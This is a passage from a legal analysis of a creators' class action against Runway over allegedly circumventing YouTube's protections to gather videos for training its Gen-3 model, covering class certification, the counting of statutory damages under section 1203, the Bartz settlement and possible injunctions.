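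The judge must also find that Gardner and his lawyers would represent the class adequately. Gardner's *Class Action Complaint* cites the lawyers' experience in class actions, including privacy and data security cases, and that experience would probably be enough. A conflict among creators could cause more trouble, because someone with 2,000 videos would want a settlement to pay for each video, while someone with three might prefer equal payments. In *In re Literary Works* (2011), the Second Circuit rejected a settlement for freelance writers because nobody had separately represented those with the weakest claims. Creators could avoid this problem by choosing representatives with channels of different sizes.

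### Ownership and licences

For a class seeking money, Rule 23(b)(3) also requires that common questions outweigh individual ones. This is the hardest requirement for creators, mainly because ownership can differ from video to video. The uploader may own all, some or none of a video, which can include a licensed song, footage from a television programme, or a sequence that a freelance editor made.

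Questions about who owned the works defeated an earlier class action against YouTube, *Schneider v. YouTube*. In his 2023 *Order re Motions to Certify Class and Exclude Experts*, Judge Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to certify any of four proposed classes. The composer Maria Schneider disputed whether a company connected to her publisher could license her music to YouTube. Another plaintiff's representative could not say which of two companies with the same name owned its works. The plaintiffs proposed using successful takedown notices as proof of ownership, but Donato found that YouTube mostly checked whether the notices were complete, not whether they were true. By the same reasoning, YouTube's account records could show who uploaded a video but not who owned it.

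Goldman wrote in *Class Certification Denied Over Rightsowners' Demands for Content ID Access* that the case left him sceptical of all class actions by copyright owners. Kaplan, who is hearing the New York suits against Runway, also refused to certify a copyright class in January 2023, in *Waite v. UMG Recordings*, a case about musicians' rights to reclaim their old recordings.

Creators can distinguish *Schneider*, which concerned many infringements by many YouTube users, and YouTube already had licences for a lot of music. But Runway is one company accused of downloading videos in one campaign. In *Flo & Eddie v. Sirius XM* (2015), a Los Angeles federal judge certified a class of recording owners after the radio company admitted using their work without seeking licences. If Runway also asked nobody for permission, creators could prove that for the whole class.

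Section 1203 also helps, because it does not limit suits to copyright owners. Runway would reply that circumvention means acting without the copyright owner's authority, so someone still has to identify the owner. But if no one gave Runway permission, it lacked the owner's authority whoever the owner was. The court could then leave most ownership disputes until it divided the money.

Some creators gave permission by releasing their videos under YouTube's Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, with credit. In version 4.0 of the licence, the creator also agrees not to forbid circumventing technical protections when a permitted use requires it. Runway could rely on this, though creators could answer that Runway gave them no credit. The lawyers could exclude these videos from the class without a judge having to examine each one, because YouTube records each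 video's licence. They could also exclude creators who turned on YouTube's setting that allows outside companies to train on their videos.

Songs and borrowed clips are more difficult because they create competing claims to the same video. Alsup dealt with a similar problem between authors and publishers by allowing only one recovery per book. Anyone claiming money had to swear to their ownership and notify others with a possible interest, and the court would settle any dispute. He expected few disputes because authors and publishers do business together, which a YouTuber and the owner of a background song are less likely to do.

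### The list of works

Alsup certified the *Bartz* class on condition that the plaintiffs file a list of the books with each one's title, author, publisher, registration details and standard identifying number. The plaintiffs could compile the list because Anthropic had downloaded catalogues with the pirated files. They could also use hash values, short codes computed from a file's contents, to check which files Anthropic had.

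Alsup refused to certify a class for a third collection, Books3, because its records were too poor. It identified some books only by file names such as "math", and other files contained only part of a book.

Runway's records may or may not make the videos it used easy to identify. Every YouTube video has a unique identifier that leads to its title, channel and upload date, and YouTube-DL normally includes that identifier in the name of the file it saves. If Runway kept those file names, creators could list the videos quite easily. If it cut the videos into short clips and discarded the names, creators would need software to match the clips with the originals. The leaked spreadsheet could not replace these records.

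Every book on the *Bartz* list had a copyright registration, and the law presumes that a timely registration is accurate, including what it records about ownership. A class of unregistered videos would lack that evidence, and limiting the class to registered videos would leave out most creators.

Anthropic had downloaded up to seven million copies from the two libraries, but the final *Bartz* list had 482,460 works, because many copies were duplicates and others did not qualify. Gardner's estimate of more than a million class members would probably shrink too.

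The class would have to exclude anyone whose video Runway listed but never downloaded, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages.

### The class definition and the chance of certification

Gardner's proposed class definition is circular because it includes only people whose videos Runway took by circumvention. Lawyers call this a "fail-safe" class, and the Ninth Circuit disapproved of such classes in *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022).

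Alsup's definition avoided this by covering the owners of registered books that Anthropic had downloaded. Gardner could define his class by Runway's download records, and a judge can rewrite the definition.

Runway might argue that creators do not need a class. Anthropic's lawyers said statutory damages made it worthwhile for authors to sue individually, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*. The judge in the 2013 YouTube case made the same point, but Tushnet (2013), a law professor, doubted that individual suits would get far either.

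That argument is weaker for Runway than it was for Anthropic. An author can win up to $150,000 for a wilfully infringed book, whereas a YouTuber with ten videos could win at most $25,000 if each download counted as one act. The argument is stronger against creators with over a thousand videos.

Gardner has also asked for two narrower kinds of class in case a judge refuses to certify one for damages. The first would seek only an order against Runway's conduct, and would not have to show that common questions outweigh individual ones. With the second, the court would decide particular questions for the class, such as whether the cipher is an access control, and leave the rest to separate cases. Donato refused to certify the second kind in *Schneider*.

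A judge would probably reject the class as Gardner has defined it. A class based on Runway's download records would have a reasonable chance of being certified, particularly if it left out videos with obvious licensing problems. Either side could then ask an appeals court for immediate review, as Anthropic did before it settled.

### Damages for each act

Under section 1203 of the US Code, *Civil remedies*, a person harmed by circumvention can choose to recover either their actual losses plus any profits the violator made from the violation, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention", as the court considers just.

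Statutory damages suit a class much better, since nobody has to calculate what each creator lost. If the class had a million members and one act were counted for each, the total would be between $200 million and $2.5 billion. According to AI Law Wiki, Spagnola says Runway took more than 1,200 of her videos. If each of 1,200 videos counted as one act, she could recover between $240,000 and $3 million.

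Unlike copyright law, section 1203 does not set a higher range of damages for wilful violations. Evidence that Runway knew what it was doing could still persuade a court to award more within the range. A court can triple the damages only if the violator broke section 1201 or 1202 again within three years of a final judgment against it.

A court can also reduce the damages, even to zero, if Runway proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking the law. Runway could point out that judges and lawyers disagree about whether YouTube's barriers are access controls. Creators would cite Runway's alleged use of proxies to avoid being blocked, and the 2022 ruling in *Yout*, which came almost two years before Gen-3's release. Runway would probably find it hard to prove that it had no reason to believe it was breaking the law.

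Suing also carries a financial risk for Gardner, because the court may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees.

### What counts as an act

Section 1203 does not say what counts as one act when software downloads thousands of videos. The table shows how much the answer matters.

| What is counted | Number | At $200 each | At $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scraping run | 1 | $200 | $2,500 |
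| Channels on the leaked list, by the lower count | 3,900 | $780,000 | $9.75 million |
| Videos listed for four news channels | 105,000 | $21 million | $262.5 million |
| A million videos, or one act for each of a million members | 1,000,000 | $200 million | $2.5 billion |

Damages could therefore total billions of dollars even if Gardner's lawyers have greatly overestimated the size of the class. If Runway had taken an average of 250 videos from each of 4,000 creators, it would have taken a million videos, and each creator would receive an average of $50,000 to $625,000 before legal fees.

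In *Sony v. Filipiak* (2005), a California trial judge awarded damages for each device sold by a man who dealt in chips for defeating the PlayStation's copy protection. Creators could argue that each download should likewise count separately. But the statute distinguishes devices from acts of circumvention, so the case does not settle what counts as one act.

*McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007) is more useful to Runway. A Pennsylvania judge held that the news agency committed one violation of section 1202 when it sent a photograph to its many subscribers, because the count depended on the agency's acts, not on the number of recipients. Runway could argue that starting its crawler was a single act. Creators could reply that the agency sent out one photograph, while Runway took many separate works.

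Counting each video as a separate act makes the most sense for the cipher. Every video has its own file address, so the software has to obtain a valid signature each time. A channel has no such protection of its own, which weighs against counting by channel. If a whole scraping run counted as one act, a company would owe the same for taking a million videos as for taking one.

The number of acts could be much lower if the creators rely on YouTube's blocks on suspicious internet addresses. A program that switches to a new address might download hundreds of videos before YouTube blocks it again. Each switch would then be one act, and the creators would need Runway's records to count the switches. This gives them another reason to base their claim on the cipher.

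Copyright infringement law avoids much of this problem because it generally allows one statutory award per work in each lawsuit. Anthropic therefore could not owe twice for a book it copied from both libraries. Section 1203 has no such rule, so creators could ask for two awards if Runway downloaded the same video twice.

### Limits on a very large award

Runway could not easily pay the sums at the top of the range. An award of $200 million would equal about a year of its recurring revenue, and $2.5 billion is almost half its reported valuation.

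The Ninth Circuit held in *Bateman v. American Multi-Cinema* (2010) that a judge cannot refuse to certify a class just because the possible damages are enormous. Alsup cited that ruling when Anthropic warned that it faced ruinous damages.

The Constitution may still limit the award after trial. In *St. Louis, I.M. & S. Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court held that damages fixed by statute violate due process if they are so severe that they are wholly disproportionate to the offence. The Ninth Circuit applied that test to a class action in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022). A jury had found that a company made about 1.85 million illegal automated calls, and the minimum of $500 per call brought the award to $925 million. The appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether the total was unconstitutional, even though $500 for a single call was not.

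Runway could make the same argument, particularly if creators could not show much actual loss. A judge might then reduce the total to less than $200 per act. Creators would reply that Congress chose the minimum to deter circumvention, and that the total is large only because Runway took so many videos.

### Comparison with the *Bartz* settlement

The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement comes to about $3,000 per listed book before costs and fees, more than section 1203 allows for a single act. Judge Martínez-Olguín noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that the amount per book was four times the usual statutory minimum. She rejected objections that the settlement was too low, partly because an award of several billion dollars could have led to a constitutional challenge and years of delay.

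The Anthropic settlement does not provide a formula for valuing the claims against Runway. Its $3,000 per book was four times the minimum Anthropic faced, and four times the section 1203 minimum would be $800 per act, or $800 million for a million acts. But $3,000 was also 2% of the maximum Anthropic faced, and 2% of the section 1203 maximum would be $50 per act, or $50 million for a million acts.

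The authors who sued Anthropic were also in a stronger position when they settled. Alsup had already rejected Anthropic's fair use defence for the pirated library and certified the class, and the two sides had exchanged extensive evidence. The creators suing Runway have so far only survived a motion to dismiss in New York. Anthropic also had far more money than Runway. Any settlement at this stage would probably be a small fraction of $1.5 billion.

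Runway could pay a settlement over time, as Anthropic is doing. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the administrators planned to send authors about 70% of their money in the week of 23 November 2026 and the rest after Anthropic's final payment. The authors sued in August 2024, so under that plan they would wait more than two years to be paid, even though their case was fast and successful.

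Lawyers' fees would reduce what creators received. The *Bartz* lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund and later for 12.5%, but Martínez-Olguín thought even 12.5% would be a windfall for the hours they had worked. The court awarded them about $101 million, or roughly 7%, and two firms that received nothing have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

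### What an injunction could require

Section 1203 lets a judge issue an injunction to prevent circumvention. The order could bar Runway from using downloading software that bypasses YouTube's barriers and require it to keep records of where its videos come from. Gardner's lawyers also suggest ordering Runway to follow YouTube's terms of service, but that would go further than the statute allows, because breaking the terms is not in itself circumvention.

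To get an injunction, Gardner would generally have to prove harm that money cannot repair, among other things, under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). A court would also want evidence that Runway was likely to circumvent the barriers again. The leak concerned videos for Gen-3, and there is little public evidence about how Runway has collected data since. Its continued work on new video models suggests that it needs more footage, but it could be getting that footage legally.

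It is less clear whether a court could order changes to a trained model. In a final judgment, a court can order the modification or destruction of "any device or product involved in the violation". While the case is pending, it can also impound such a device or product. Gardner requests this remedy but doesn't say what he wants impounded. The quoted wording clearly covers Runway's downloading software if Runway used it for circumvention.

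Creators could argue that Gen-3 is also a product "involved in the violation", because Runway took the videos to build it. Runway would answer that the violation ended when it obtained the files, and that a model it trained later played no part in getting past YouTube's barriers. Runway has the better reading. The law on copyright infringement expressly lets courts order the destruction of illegal copies, but section 1203 mentions only devices and products. Runway might therefore be able to challenge even an order to delete the downloaded videos.

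Deleting models has some precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. But Everalbum agreed to this in a settlement under a different law.

An order against Gen-3 would also be difficult to tailor. Training spreads the influence of each video across the whole model, so Runway could not just cut out one creator's work. Runway would probably have to withdraw the model or retrain it without the disputed videos. A judge might see either step as excessive if those videos were a small part of the training data. Withdrawing Gen-3 would hurt Runway relatively little now that it has newer models, unless creators could show that those models depended on the same videos.

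The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated copies but not its models. One author asked for the models to be deleted, and Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. Anthropic had also stated that none of its commercially released language models had been trained on the two pirated collections. If the leaked spreadsheet is what it appears to be, Runway could not easily make a similar statement about Gen-3.
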